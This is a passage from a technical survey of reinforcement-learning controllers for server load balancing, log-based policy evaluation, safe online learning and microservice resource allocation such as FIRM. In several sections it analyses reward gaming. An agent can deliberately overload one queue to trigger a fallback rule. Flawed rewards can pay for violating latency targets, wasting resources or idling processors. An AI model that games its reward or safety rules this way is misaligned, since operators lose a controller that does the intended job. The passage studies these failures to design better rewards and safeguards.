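| Three of 10 s | 13.3 s | 20 s at first, then 5 s more in every cycle |

Reserving a server is harder when the system is busier. In Park's default setting, the load is about 91% of total capacity, and if an agent reserved the fastest server, the other nine would have only 82.5% of it. The jobs allowed on the reserved server would have to make up at least 9% of the work, or the other queues would grow without limit.

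The agent could in principle have detected the problem, since its state includes every queue. But it observes the size of only one job at a time, not the mix of sizes. States in which the reserved server is idle and all the others have long queues would also have been rare in training, so the agent had little chance to learn how to respond to them.

Mao and colleagues compared agents trained on different job size distributions and found that one of the distributions made the agent more robust than the two-sized mix did. Decima's training on several arrival rates is the same remedy, and both reduce performance on any one workload. *Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2019) gives this loss as one reason to train on the live system.

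A designer could also discourage reservations by rewarding balance. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two such rewards, both based on the time l_j that each server j needs to finish its remaining jobs. One is minus the variance of these times. The other is the product of l_j / max(l) over all servers, which is 1 when the times are equal and 0 when any server is idle. Both rewards compare times instead of numbers of jobs, so they don't treat equal queues on unequal servers as balanced. Maximising either helps minimise the makespan, the time until the last job is done.

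But a policy with a shorter makespan can have a longer mean completion time. In the first mix of the example, shortest queue finishes each cycle's work in 15 seconds and the reserving policy takes 20, so a reward for balance favours shortest queue, although its mean completion time is more than twice as long. The same reward would prevent the overload in the second mix, so rewarding balance gives up some speed on a favourable mix to protect against an unfavourable one.

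How much a more complex load-balancing rule can speed up jobs depends on the number of servers. Yildiz, Rolich and Baiocchi (2025), in *The Merit of Simple Policies*, simulated clusters with workloads derived from Google's measurements, varying the number of servers while keeping total computing power constant. With enough servers, Join Idle Queue, a rule that sends each job to an idle server if there is one, did as well as more complex rules that use job sizes. When some server is usually idle, small jobs rarely wait behind large ones, so reserving servers for small jobs helps little.

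### Discounted and average reward

Even when the workload never changes, training on a discounted return can make a load balancer choose the wrong server, as in Mao and colleagues' example of a large job on a slow server. The size of the error can be estimated from Park's default setting, where a job of 2,100 units takes 2,000 time units on the fastest server and 14,000 on the slowest. About 36 more jobs arrive before it finishes on the fastest server, and about 255 on the slowest. If the penalty is one point per job for each gap between arrivals that the job is present, choosing the slow server adds 219 points for this job alone. Suppose that on the fast server the large job would delay small ones, adding 150 points spread over the first 36 arrivals. The fast server is then better by 69 points. With a discount of γ = 0.99, however, the 219 later points count as 62 and the 150 earlier ones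 as 126, so an agent trained on the discounted return would pick the slow server.

According to *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025), a discounted agent fails to optimise for effects that last longer than about 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. Raising γ extends this limit but makes training harder. If 20 jobs are present on average, the return is about −2,000 at γ = 0.99 and −20,000 at γ = 0.999, and the agent still has to detect a difference of 69 points between two choices. At γ = 1, the sum grows without limit. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Radio Resource Management* (2025) reports the same pattern when dividing radio capacity among users. A larger γ improved the results, but setting it to 1 helped only at first and later made training unstable.

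As in Decima's training, the average-reward objective drops the discount and subtracts the long-run average reward per step, ρ, from every reward:

(r₀ − ρ) + (r₁ − ρ) + (r₂ − ρ) + …

If ρ is −20 and a decision leads to rewards of −17, −19 and then −20 at every later step, the sum is 3 + 1 = 4. As long as the queues are stable, the effect of any one decision fades, so the expected sum is finite without a discount. A delay 250 steps later counts as much as an immediate one, and the fast server's 69-point advantage counts in full.

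Many training methods need only a small change to use average reward instead of discounted reward. Mao and colleagues trained Park's load balancer with A2C, in which one network, the actor, chooses actions and a second, the critic, predicts the value V(s) of each state. In the discounted form, the critic learns from the error r + γV(s′) − V(s), where s′ is the next state. In the average-reward form, the error is r − ρ + V(s′) − V(s). *Empirical Evaluation of Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Service Control* (2026) applies this form to A2C, REINFORCE and PPO on a single queue.

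The average-reward objective matches what operators measure. *From Set Convergence to Pointwise Convergence* (2025) notes that queueing systems have no natural end and that people judge them by long-run delay, queue length or throughput. But a long-run average exists only if the policy keeps up with arrivals, and an untrained policy often doesn't. Decima worked around this problem by using short episodes early in training. The average-reward objective also wouldn't have prevented the reserved-server failure, because ρ is an average over the training workload. If small jobs are plentiful in training, reserving a server for them improves the average.

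### Scoring a policy from logs

Learning from logs doesn't require a model of the servers. Lecuyer, Lockerman and colleagues (2017), in *Harvesting Randomness to Optimize Distributed Systems*, observed that many systems already make random choices, for example when a load balancer picks a server at random. Each random choice serves as a small experiment, so if the log records the state x, the action a, the result r and the probability p with which the system chose that action, an engineer can estimate, without running it, how a different policy would have performed.

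The method, inverse propensity scoring, keeps the logged decisions that agree with the new policy, π, and gives each one a weight of 1/p:

score(π) = (1/N) Σ_t 1[π(x_t) = a_t] r_t / p_t.

The term 1[…] is 1 if the new policy would have made the logged choice and 0 otherwise. Suppose a load balancer chooses between two servers by coin toss, and four requests take 0.3 seconds on server 1, 0.6 on server 2, 0.3 on server 1 and 0.5 on server 2. The policy "always use server 1" matches the first and third choices, so its score is (0.3/0.5 + 0.3/0.5)/4 = 0.3 seconds. Each match counts double because the coin toss selects server 1 with probability 0.5. The method can't score a policy that makes choices the logged system never made.

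One log can be used to evaluate any number of policies, but a live trial has to split its traffic among them. With K candidate policies, the error grows roughly with the square root of log K when they are scored from logs, and with the square root of K when they are tested live. An engineer could therefore search through a million policies using a few million logged decisions.

Lecuyer and colleagues first tried this on a different decision, how long Microsoft's Azure cloud should wait for an unresponsive machine before rebooting it. Azure had always waited the full ten minutes, so its records showed what would have happened after any shorter wait. The researchers could therefore simulate random choices and compare the scores with the true values. With 3,500 data points, the median error was 8%.

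The method assumes that a decision does not change the states in which later decisions are made. This is nearly true of rebooting a machine, which has little effect on the next one that fails. It is not true of load balancing, because every request sent to a server adds to that server's load.

To see how much this matters, Lecuyer and colleagues used Nginx, a web server that can also act as a load balancer, to route requests to two servers. Each server's response time rose linearly with its number of open connections, and server 2 was slower than server 1 by a constant amount. They collected a log under random routing, used it to score four policies, and then ran all four.

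| Policy | Mean response time estimated from logs | Mean response time when run |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 s | 0.44 s |
| Fewest open connections | 0.36 s | 0.38 s |
| Always server 1 | 0.31 s | 0.70 s |
| Learned from the log | 0.32 s | 0.35 s |

The "always server 1" policy had the best score but was the slowest when it ran, slower even than random routing. In the log, server 1 responded in 0.31 seconds while handling only about half the requests. Under the policy, it had to handle all of them.

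Little's law explains why the response time more than doubled, from 0.31 to 0.70 seconds. If requests arrived at the same rate in both cases, server 1 received twice as many and each stayed 2.26 times as long, so it had about 4.5 times as many open connections. The two response times fit a fixed 0.20 seconds plus a part that depends on load, which rose from 0.11 to 0.50 seconds.

The policy learned from the same log had a mean response time 8% below that of the fewest-connections rule. The learning algorithm had estimated each server's response time from its current load, and the policy picked the server with the lower estimate. When server 1 filled up, its estimated response time rose and the policy sent requests to server 2. The estimates were for particular loads, so they remained useful when the loads changed, whereas the score for "always server 1" was an average over loads that no longer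 occurred.

That success was probably due largely to the simple relation between load and response time, and to random routing, which produced logs of both servers at many different loads. *Lodestar* (2026) reports a less successful case with language-model servers. Its designers used logs from two rule-based routers to train a predictor of the delay before a model's first word. The predictions were fairly accurate on logged requests set aside for testing. Once the predictor was used to choose servers, its predictions were consistently too low and no longer distinguished the faster servers from the slower ones.

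The engineer could in theory correct the scores by matching whole sequences of decisions instead of single ones, but the log contains almost no evidence about a policy that always picks server 1. If a coin toss decides between two servers, server 1 comes up twenty times in a row only about once in a million attempts. Lecuyer and colleagues suggest randomising each server's share of the traffic over a longer stretch of requests, so that the log includes periods when one server takes most of the load.

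### Correcting the bias

Simulators that replay logs can have a similar bias. *CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) studies eight servers of unequal speed, with a log of how long each job took on the server that ran it. A simulator that reuses that time for another server treats all servers as equally fast. A neural network trained on the log also learns to repeat the recorded time, because the log never shows the same job on two servers.

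CausalSim instead infers each job's hidden size. It requires logs from a trial that assigned several routing policies at random, so job sizes have the same distribution under each policy. Any systematic difference in processing times must then come from the policies' choice of servers. When simulating policies that were not in its training data, CausalSim had a median error of 27% in response time, against 468% for the ordinary network. The test was synthetic, and a 27% error is larger than the gap between many competing policies.

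The same bias occurs in trials on live traffic. Jia, Johari and colleagues (2026), in *Experimentation for Different Scheduling Policies on Queues*, simulated a trial that assigns each request, with equal probability, to one of two rules sharing the same 20 servers. One rule picks the shorter of two randomly chosen queues, and the other picks the shortest of three. The three-queue rule keeps the queues more even, which also benefits requests that follow the two-queue rule, so a direct comparison understates the difference. At 95% load, switching all requests from the three-queue rule to the two-queue rule would increase the mean response time by 0.797 times the mean service time, but the direct comparison gave an increase of only 0.360 times.

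To correct this, Jia and colleagues also count the response times of the next 570 requests, each measured against the average, when judging a decision. This is the undiscounted sum from average-reward training, cut off after a fixed number of steps. The sum is very noisy, so they compute a second version from queue lengths, which by Little's law should give the same answer in the long run, and combine the two so that much of the noise cancels. The corrected estimate was 0.737, with a standard deviation of 0.115 between runs, even though each run contained about 19 million jobs. The direct comparison varied by less than 0.001, so an operator could easily have mistaken it for reliable.

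A direct comparison can even make the slower rule look faster. In another test, each request had to wait for the chosen servers to report their queue lengths, which takes longer with three servers than with two. At 90% load, the two-queue rule was slower by 0.233, but the direct comparison showed it as faster by 0.017. The corrected estimate showed it as slower by 0.308, which is the right direction but about a third too high.

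A sound routing rule can keep making mistakes if its settings come from old data. *Learning Adaptive SED for heterogeneous load balancing* (van Kempen, Sanders and colleagues, 2026) analyses a rule that sends each request to the server with the shortest expected delay, (q + 1)/μ, where q is the number of requests at the server and μ is its speed. Suppose server 1 has speed 1 and server 2 has speed 2.5, but an engineer has used a log to estimate server 2's speed as 3.5. With one request at server 1 and five at server 2, the expected delays are 2 and 2.4, so the request should go to server 1. With the wrong estimate, the calculated delay at server 2 is only 1.7, so the rule sends the request there. These errors keep accumulating as long as the estimate stays fixed, and in the paper's simulations they did so even when the estimate was off by 1%.

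If the estimated ratio of speeds is off by 1%, the wrong server's expected delay is at most about 1% longer than the right one's. Larger errors can add more delay, and a server's speed can change after the log ends. The researchers' algorithm updates its estimates as requests finish and occasionally sends requests to a server it has too little data about. They prove that if the speeds stay constant, the expected number of wrong choices stays finite however long the system runs. Without those extra requests, a load balancer with a poor initial estimate and light traffic may use only the slower server and never collect the data needed to correct the estimate.

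## Learning while serving traffic, with a fallback rule

An agent that trains on live traffic needs neither a simulator nor a log, and it can adapt to workloads that nobody anticipated. But it learns partly by making bad choices, which slow down real requests and can leave a backlog so large that the agent gets no useful practice. In their 2019 paper on safe online learning, Mao and colleagues proposed a simple, stable fallback rule that takes over whenever the queues grow too long. They tested it on a simulated load balancer.

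### Servers, timeouts and duplicate requests

For each request, the agent picks one of ten servers and one of seven timeouts, from 5 to 50 ms. If the server has not answered before the timeout, the load balancer sends a duplicate to another server, and the user gets whichever answer comes first. This helps when a request is stuck behind a large job or on a slow machine. Duplicates also use capacity, because the simulated servers finish every copy, even after another has answered. At 60% load, duplicating every request would raise the load to 120%. A short timeout that works well at low load can therefore overwhelm the servers at high load.

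The state is the length of each server's queue, plus a record of which servers already have a copy of the request. The reward at step i is

r_i = −(t_i − t_(i−1)) M_i,

where t_i is the time of the step and M_i is the number of unfinished requests across all the servers. This is the penalty from Decima and Park again, with requests in place of jobs. A request with copies on two servers presumably counts twice, which would give the agent a further reason not to send needless duplicates.

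### The fallback rule and how an agent can exploit it

Mao and colleagues mark a state as safe if the longest queue holds fewer than 100 requests. Queue length is a proxy for whether requests arrive faster than the servers finish them, which is hard to measure directly. If requests do arrive faster, some queue will eventually pass any threshold.

When a queue reaches 100, the fallback rule overrides the agent. It sends one copy of each request to the server with the shortest queue, and stays in force until all the queues are empty. The rule only has to drain the queues, even if slowly, and it does so as long as the load is below the servers' total capacity.

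While the rule is active, the agent receives an extra penalty. Training minimises

Σ (t_i − t_(i−1)) M_i + β Σ (t_i − t_(i−1)) F_i,

where F_i is 1 if the fallback rule is in control and 0 otherwise. Mao and colleagues set β to 500, so a period under the rule costs as much as having 500 more unfinished requests for the same period.

Without this penalty, they explain, the agent would learn to break the safety condition on purpose. An untrained policy chooses almost at random, so the shortest-queue rule does better. Suppose an average of 600 requests are unfinished when the agent is in control and 200 when the rule is. The agent can then lose fewer points by sending every request to one server until the queue reaches 100 and the rule takes over. Once it learns this, it gets little practice at routing well and may never find a policy that beats the rule. With β = 500, the agent loses 700 points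 per unit of time under the rule instead of 200, so it does better by staying in control. In this example β has to be more than 400, the gap between the early policy and the rule, which an operator would not know in advance.

The fallback rule also reduces the data available for training. Mao and colleagues discard the experience collected under the rule because their policy-gradient method can learn without bias only from actions that the policy itself chose. The loss is greatest just after a workload shift, when the rule is active most often and the agent has the most to learn.

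### When the safety condition leaves the best policy unchanged

A fallback rule could prevent an agent from learning the best policy if that policy passes through states marked unsafe. Mao and colleagues prove that the rule cannot prevent the agent from learning the best policy if that policy never enters an unsafe state. Their theorem applies to an idealised version of the problem, in which a system that enters an unsafe state stays there forever and the reward is minus infinity.

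The proof defines a doomed state as one from which the system may reach an unsafe state whatever the agent does. The expected return from a doomed state is minus infinity. The best policy for the original problem never enters such a state, so it earns the same return in both versions. Any other policy earns either the same return as before or minus infinity, so it cannot earn more than the best one.

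The premise fails in an overload, when requests arrive faster than the ten servers together can process them. Every policy then eventually lets a queue reach 100, so every policy has a return of minus infinity and the theorem cannot be used to rank them. In practice, the fallback rule cannot drain the queues, so the agent never regains control.

Random arrivals violate the theorem's premise even at moderate load. If 991 requests arrive before any finishes, at least one of the ten queues must reach 100. Such a burst is extremely unlikely, but the theorem requires a probability of exactly zero, so it supports the design without strictly applying to it. A rare violation does little harm in the working system because the penalty is finite and a rule restores normal operation.

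Using the same queue threshold for every server could penalise a good policy. The fastest simulated server is seven times as fast as the slowest, so it processes 100 requests in about the time the slowest takes to process 14. Under heavy load, a good policy might therefore keep a queue at the fastest server that exceeds the threshold.

### Three sudden changes

The simulated servers have the same range of speeds as Park's, and job sizes again follow a Pareto distribution. While the agent was training, Mao and colleagues changed the workload three times without warning. They first increased the proportion of small requests, then doubled the arrival rate, and finally shuffled the speeds among the servers. Each time, the old policy soon drove a queue past 100 and the fallback rule took over. The longest queue stayed below 300 and response times stayed below the 100 ms target while the agent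 adapted.

To adapt, the agent has to try actions it had stopped choosing, so its training objective includes a bonus for randomness. If the fallback rule has been inactive for 500,000 actions, each new violation raises the weight of this bonus by 1, up to a limit of 10. The weight then falls by 0.0001 per action, so it takes 100,000 actions to fall from 10 to zero. Mao and colleagues set these numbers by hand and doubt that they would suit other applications.

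This scheme detects only changes that make queues dangerously long. If the load halved, the policy learned for the busy period would send too few duplicates, but no queue would reach 100, so the agent would not resume exploring.

The fallback rule mattered most at the start of training. Without it, the agent sent too many duplicates and chose servers badly, and the queues grew without limit within the first 1% of the experiment. With the rule, the agent still broke the safety condition regularly in this period, but response times rarely exceeded 100 ms. Users of a live service would have noticed the untrained agent, but the service would have kept running.

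After adapting, the agent reduced both mean and 90th-percentile response times by 9.8% compared with the best fixed rule under the first workload, and by 11.5% under the third, which had twice the arrival rate. The agent sent fewer duplicates and chose longer timeouts in the busier conditions, while no fixed rule did well in both. The fixed rules used only the two extreme timeouts, 5 and 50 ms, so tuning the timeout for each workload might have closed some of the gap.

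### Learning a new workload without forgetting the old one

Mao and colleagues never tested a return to an earlier workload, which happens every day in real services as traffic rises and falls. Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems*. *How Reinforcement Learning Systems Fail and What to do About It* (2022) is a shorter version of the study.

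They also simulated ten servers, but their agent controls only the timeout, and a fixed rule sends every request to the shortest queue. Every 500 ms, the agent sets the timeout for all requests that arrive in the next interval. It can choose one of six timeouts from 3 to 300 ms or turn duplicates off. The reward is minus the 95th-percentile response time in the interval.

The simulator makes one request in ten take ten times as long as normal, to represent requests slowed by other work on the same machine or by a pause to reclaim memory. These stragglers make up most of the slowest 5% of requests. If a duplicate's chance of being slow is independent of the original's, both copies are slow only 1% of the time, so sending duplicates can greatly reduce 95th-percentile latency. Arrival rates and job sizes come from a day of records from a large web company's production cluster.

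Training in advance did not work well here. An agent trained on one service's traffic had a 95th-percentile response time 188% higher than that of a policy trained for the test workload. On another workload, the difference was 38%. Training on the live workload without a safeguard was worse. In some runs the agent learned nothing and the queues grew to tens of thousands of requests.

Hamadanian and colleagues describe how an agent that sets the timeout for duplicating requests can fail to learn once queues grow long. Every request then takes more than 300 ms, which exceeds every timeout the agent can choose, so the load balancer duplicates them all. The queues can drain only if the agent turns duplication off, which an agent choosing at random does one time in seven. While it tries the other options, the queues grow and it keeps reaching new states, so it never spends long enough in similar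 states to learn what works. Their safeguard turns duplication off when any queue passes 50 requests and returns control to the agent when every queue is down to about three. With it, response times in the exploration phase were up to ten times lower.

The agent needs about 728,000 decisions to learn one workload, which takes more than four days of traffic at one decision every 500 ms. For much of that time, it deliberately tries inferior actions. Repeating the process whenever the workload changes would mean days more of this, even with a safeguard. But an agent that explored only once, early on, could afterwards make only small adjustments to its policy, and it did badly on later workloads.

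The best compromise was to explore once for each new workload and retain what was learned. An ordinary neural network does not retain it, because it uses the same weights for every workload. Days of training on workload B also change the network's outputs for workload A's states, and the training method has already discarded the data from A that would have revealed the harm. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In one experiment, when an earlier workload returned, the agent performed as though it had never trained on it.

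Hamadanian and colleagues' remedy is to train a separate policy, or expert, for each workload and have a detector choose among them. A simpler alternative is to add the arrival rate and job sizes to a single policy's inputs so that it can tell the workloads apart. The team compared the two approaches on workloads that changed at different speeds.

- **Slow changes.** When each workload lasted as long as it takes to learn one, the experts did much better. The extra inputs barely varied during any stretch of training, so the single policy learned little from them and still forgot.
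- **Fast changes.** When each workload lasted a thousandth of that time, or about six minutes, the single policy with extra inputs did as well as the experts. Every stretch of training now included all the workloads, so the policy had no chance to forget any of them.

Experts that also received the extra inputs did well in both cases. The detector sometimes picked the wrong expert, but a 10% error rate did no measurable harm.

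An agent can also store its old data and keep training on it. Hamadanian and colleagues tried this with DQN, a method that learns to predict the return of each action and can use data from earlier policies. A small store lost the data from old workloads. A large store held so much old data that a new workload made up only a tiny share of it, and the agent learned the new workload poorly. With a small and a large store combined, the agent handled new workloads well but forgot a workload that returned after a long absence. Giving each workload its own store fixed that, but the agent did less well when a new workload appeared late in training.

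Training one network on several workloads also favours predictions for the slower workloads at the expense of the faster ones, unless the designer rescales the rewards. Typical response times might be 10 ms in one workload and 500 ms in another. DQN squares prediction errors during training, so a 10% error adds 1 to the training error for the first workload and 2,500 for the second.

### Detecting a change

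Separate experts are useful only if the system can identify which workload is active. Generic change-point detectors learn to predict the system's next state and flag a new workload when the predictions fail. Hamadanian and colleagues tried a recent one on two production traces. With its default settings, it created hundreds of policies. After they tuned it to create about as many as their own detector did, it still did no better than a single policy. In the first trace, the load changed too smoothly to show a clear break. In the second, the load changed too often to give the detector the stable period it needs after each change.

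Their own detector uses only arrival rates and job sizes, which they knew to be important, and groups similar readings together. It found three kinds of traffic in the smooth trace and two, idle and busy, in the other. On the smooth trace, the experts' 95th-percentile response times were 22% lower on average than a single policy's. The single policy had finished exploring during medium load, and did worst when the load was low or high. This result may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers fitted the detector to the same trace they used in the test. An operator would have to fit it to past traffic and hope that future traffic falls into the same groups.

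The detector also cannot detect changes in anything it doesn't measure. If a software update slowed half the servers while requests stayed the same, arrival rates would look normal and the detector might keep using an expert trained for the servers' old speeds.

A later method avoids sorting traffic into workloads. It first appeared in *Locally Constrained Policy Optimization for Online Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Input-Driven Environments* (2023), and its final version is in *Online Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Context-Driven Environments* (Hamadanian, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025). The agent stores a sample of past states and the conditions in which they occurred. At each update, it selects the stored states whose conditions differ from the present ones and limits how much the update can change the policy's choices in those states. For example, if the policy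 chose a 10 ms timeout with probability 0.8 in a night-time state, an update based on daytime traffic must keep that probability close to 0.8.

This requires only judging whether an old sample resembles current traffic, which is easier than finding exactly when a workload changed. In tests that included computer systems and simulated robots, the method beat the other online methods and did about as well as an agent trained in advance on all the traces. It preserves old behaviour but does not protect the live service while the agent explores, so an operator would still need a safeguard during that time.

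Meta-learning trains an agent across many services before deployment so that it adapts quickly to a new one. This requires access to those services' workloads in advance. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning In Non-stationary Environments* that most reinforcement-learning methods for control still assume that conditions do not change.

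### What a safeguard can hide from the agent

A safeguard can leave gaps in what an agent learns. In a second test, Hamadanian and colleagues had an agent choose the picture quality of streamed video. Their safeguard at first let the agent act only when the viewer's device had plenty of video buffered, so that a bad choice could not interrupt playback. The agent therefore had no experience of a nearly empty buffer, when its choices mattered most.

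They solved this by giving the agent a buffer reading lower than the true level. The agent trained on the false reading while the real buffer protected the viewer. This works for video because a simple formula gives the buffer's next level from the size of the next piece of video and the connection speed. It would be hard to do the same with server queues, because a false reading of 90 waiting requests would not produce the delays that 90 real requests cause.

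### Checking the data, the model and the outcome

A limit on queue length detects a problem only after the queue has grown. *SOL* (Wang, Crankshaw and colleagues, 2022) describes a Microsoft framework that adds earlier checks, for programs that manage individual servers in the Azure cloud. Azure had 77 such programs at the time, and Wang and colleagues judged that 35% of them could benefit from learning on the server itself.

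One of the test programs uses reinforcement learning to decide when to overclock a processor (run it above its normal speed). Every second, the agent observes how many instructions the processor completes and chooses a speed of 1.5, 1.9 or 2.3 GHz. It picks a speed at random 10% of the time to keep learning. The reward depends on the instruction count and the speed, because the program cannot measure response times inside customers' applications. On a workload that alternated between bursts of computation and idleness, running constantly at 2.3 GHz was 13% faster than the agent but used twice as much power.

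SOL surrounds the agent with four checks:

- **Data.** It discards impossible readings, such as more instructions per second than the processor can execute.
- **Model.** It compares the rewards from overclocking over the last ten seconds with those expected at normal speed. If overclocking isn't paying off, SOL ignores the policy's choices and sets the normal speed. The agent continues to explore and learn, so it can recover.
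- **Delay.** Each decision has an expiry time. If the agent produces no fresh decision for five seconds, a separate control loop restores the normal speed.
- **Outcome.** A final check uses other processor counters to measure how much useful work the processor has been doing. If there has been too little for 100 seconds, it turns overclocking off whatever the agent recommends.

Wang and colleagues tested the first three by causing faults on a single server.

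| Fault | Effect without the check | Effect with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of readings invalid | Performance 17% lower | No loss |
| Policy always picks the highest speed, on a workload limited by its disk | Power use 268% higher | 18% higher |
| Agent delayed by 30 seconds as the workload becomes idle | Power use 36% higher | 3% higher |

The faulty policy did well on a workload that always benefits from overclocking. An operator who watched only that workload's performance would not have noticed the fault until the workload changed. The model check could fail in a similar way if the reward were misleading, because it relies on the reward to evaluate the policy. The outcome check provides some protection against this because it uses different measurements.

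Another test program shows why an outcome check alone may be too slow. The program decides which data to move from fast memory to slow memory, with a target of keeping at least 80% of accesses in fast memory. On a workload designed to be hard to learn, it met the target 66% of the time without safeguards and 90% with all of them. With only the outcome check active, the program took several minutes to recover from one series of bad predictions. The model check stopped those predictions from taking effect.

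### Filtering actions before they take effect

A barrier function checks each action in advance and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest safe alternative. *Towards Safe Load Balancing based on Control Barrier Functions* (Dinh, Pham and Leguay, 2024) used one to divide a company's traffic between private lines and the public internet in a simulated network of four sites. Suppose a site has 10 Mbps to send and the agent assigns 70% of it to a line that can carry 6 Mbps. The barrier function reduces the share to 60%, the most the line can carry, and the agent trains on the corrected action.

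The filter also prevents the agent from increasing its reward by causing congestion. Overloaded lines drop traffic, and the remaining traffic may then arrive sooner, which raises the reward if it depends only on delay. With the best version of the filter, PPO caused no traffic loss during training, and its delays were close to the lowest possible.

Dinh and colleagues call the safety "quasi-guaranteed" because the filter searches up to 20,000 random variations of the proposed action and can miss a safe one. If it finds no safe variation, it uses the one with the lowest peak load. The search took more than 11 seconds on an ordinary processor and less than 0.1 seconds on a graphics processor. Even on the graphics processor, it is too slow for decisions about individual requests, but it is fast enough for traffic shares that change about every second.

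The filter can work in advance because the load on each line can be calculated from the traffic and the chosen shares. A load balancer that doesn't know how long requests will take can't calculate the effects of its choices this way. A fallback rule based on queue length is easier to build for such a system, but it acts only after some requests have been delayed.

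## FIRM, AWARE and REACH, which share resources among microservices

The load balancers in the last two sections send each request to a server that can answer it on its own. In a microservice application, one request passes through many services, each with its own queue, and a delay that appears in one service can be caused by another. A controller therefore has to find the cause before it can remove it.

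In *FIRM*, Qiu, Banerjee and colleagues (2020) measured how resource shortages delay requests in a benchmark application that imitates a social network. When a user publishes a post, several services process it in parallel, and the response time depends on the critical path, here the slowest chain of calls. The researchers deprived three of these services of resources, one at a time. In the three cases, the affected service took 603, 537 and 414 ms on average, and the whole request took 614, 580 and 507 ms. The critical path was different each time, so giving more capacity to one service chosen in advance could not have prevented all three delays.

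The slowest service on the critical path is not always the one that needs more resources. In the same application, the service that assembles posts had a higher median latency than the one that processes their text, but the text service's latency varied more. Adding a second copy of the text service shortened the total response time, but adding a second copy of the slower service did not help because it already had enough resources.

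When programs on one machine compete for memory bandwidth, latency rises sharply but CPU use barely changes, so an autoscaler that watches only CPU use does not react. The best remedy depends on both the scarce resource and the traffic. At 500 requests a second, enlarging an existing container reduced latency more than adding another one. At 1,500, adding containers worked better for a CPU shortage, but enlarging them was still better for a memory shortage.

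### How FIRM finds the service responsible

FIRM records when each request enters and leaves each service. When the application violates its SLO, FIRM uses these records to find the critical path. For each service on that path, it then computes the correlation between the service's latency and the whole path's latency, and the ratio of the service's 99th-percentile latency to its median. If a service usually takes 20 ms but its slowest 1% of requests take 200 ms or more, the ratio is at least 10, which suggests that requests queue there at busy moments. A service that always takes 100 ms has a ratio of 1, and more resources would probably not speed it up.

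A support vector machine, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort cases into two groups, uses these two numbers to classify the service as needing different resources or not. Qiu and colleagues produced the labels by deliberately causing shortages, so they knew which service was at fault. With several kinds of shortage at once, the classifier's accuracy averaged 93% across four applications.

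Finding the bottleneck service helps even without reinforcement learning. *SLO-Scaler* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an autoscaler that forecasts latency and adds replicas only to the services it identifies as bottlenecks. On a 12-service version of the same social network, removing the bottleneck search increased SLO violations from 6.7% to 7.9%, even though the average number of replicas rose from 3.2 to 4.1. Some of FIRM's advantage over ordinary autoscalers therefore probably comes from finding the right service, not from the learned policy.

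### FIRM's reward

Once FIRM has identified a service, an agent sets five limits for it: CPU time, memory bandwidth, processor cache, disk bandwidth and network bandwidth. If a limit would exceed what the machine has left, FIRM adds a replica elsewhere. The agent observes how much of each resource the service uses, how its latency compares with the SLO, how the arrival rate has changed and which types of request are arriving. The reward is

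r = α · SM · |R| + (1 − α) · Σ RU_i / RLT_i.

SM is the latency allowed by the SLO divided by the current latency, so the first term rewards fast responses. RU_i is the amount of resource i in use and RLT_i is its limit, so the second term rewards limits close to actual use, which leave capacity for other services. |R| is the number of resources (five) and puts the two terms on a similar scale. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets their relative importance.

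Suppose the SLO allows 200 ms and the agent can choose generous or tight resource limits. With generous limits, latency is exactly 200 ms and the service uses 40% of each limit. With tight limits, latency is 250 ms and the service uses 80%. The reward is 5α + 2(1 − α) for the generous limits and 4α + 4(1 − α) = 4 for the tight ones.

| Limits | Latency | Share of limits used | Reward at α = 0.5 | Reward at α = 0.8 |
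|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 200 ms | 40% | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Tight | 250 ms | 80% | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The agent meets the SLO only if α is above two-thirds. With equal weights, it would learn to violate the SLO by 25% because it would gain more reward from higher utilisation than it would lose from the violation. Qiu and colleagues list their training settings but give no value for α.

As printed, SM also has no upper limit. If even larger limits cut latency to 100 ms while the service used only 20% of them, SM would be 2 and the reward would be 5.5 at α = 0.5, higher than for either setting in the table. The agent would be rewarded for wasting resources to beat a target it had already met. FIRM computes SM only for services it has identified as culprits, which may limit the damage. AWARE uses a later version of the reward that sets SM to 1 whenever the service meets its SLO, which lowers the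 reward for the largest limits to 3.0.

The second term also has a weakness, because it counts all five resources equally. If a service uses 2 MB/s of disk bandwidth and has a limit of 100 MB/s, cutting the limit to 4 MB/s raises the share of the limit in use from 0.02 to 0.50. This adds as much reward as raising CPU utilisation from 40% to 88%. But the lower limit leaves little room for a burst of writes, and if the disk is mostly idle, other services don't need the bandwidth it frees.

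Neither version of the reward has a sharp drop at the SLO. A latency of 202 ms lowers SM by only 0.01 compared with 200 ms, although it counts as a violation. *Learning to Remember* (2026), on an autoscaler for functions that run on small servers near users, uses a reward with such a drop. The latency score is highest up to 20 ms, declines steadily up to 50 ms and turns sharply negative beyond that. Latency has a weight of 0.55 and CPU efficiency 0.25. But the efficiency score is highest when CPU use matches a target that the agent chooses for HPA. An agent could set the target at 20%, let HPA add replicas until CPU use fell to that level, and receive the full efficiency score while the processors were 80% idle. Latency would also be low, so the largest term in the reward would favour the same choice.

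### What FIRM gained, and over which controllers

Qiu and colleagues trained the agent on a train-booking application with 41 services and tested it on three others, including the social network. In training, they caused a new shortage or surge every three seconds on average, because ordinary traffic might not produce enough of them. They kept early episodes short, as Mao and colleagues had done with Decima, because the untrained agent left so many requests unanswered that there was little data to learn from.

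For the first 900 episodes, FIRM's agent was no better than Kubernetes' autoscaler. Once fully trained, it ended an SLO violation in 1.7 seconds on average, up to 30 times faster than the autoscaler and up to 9 times faster than a rule that raises limits in fixed steps and cuts them by a fixed fraction. On the test applications, FIRM had up to 16 times fewer SLO violations than the autoscaler and up to 9 times fewer than the step rule, while requesting 29–62% less CPU.

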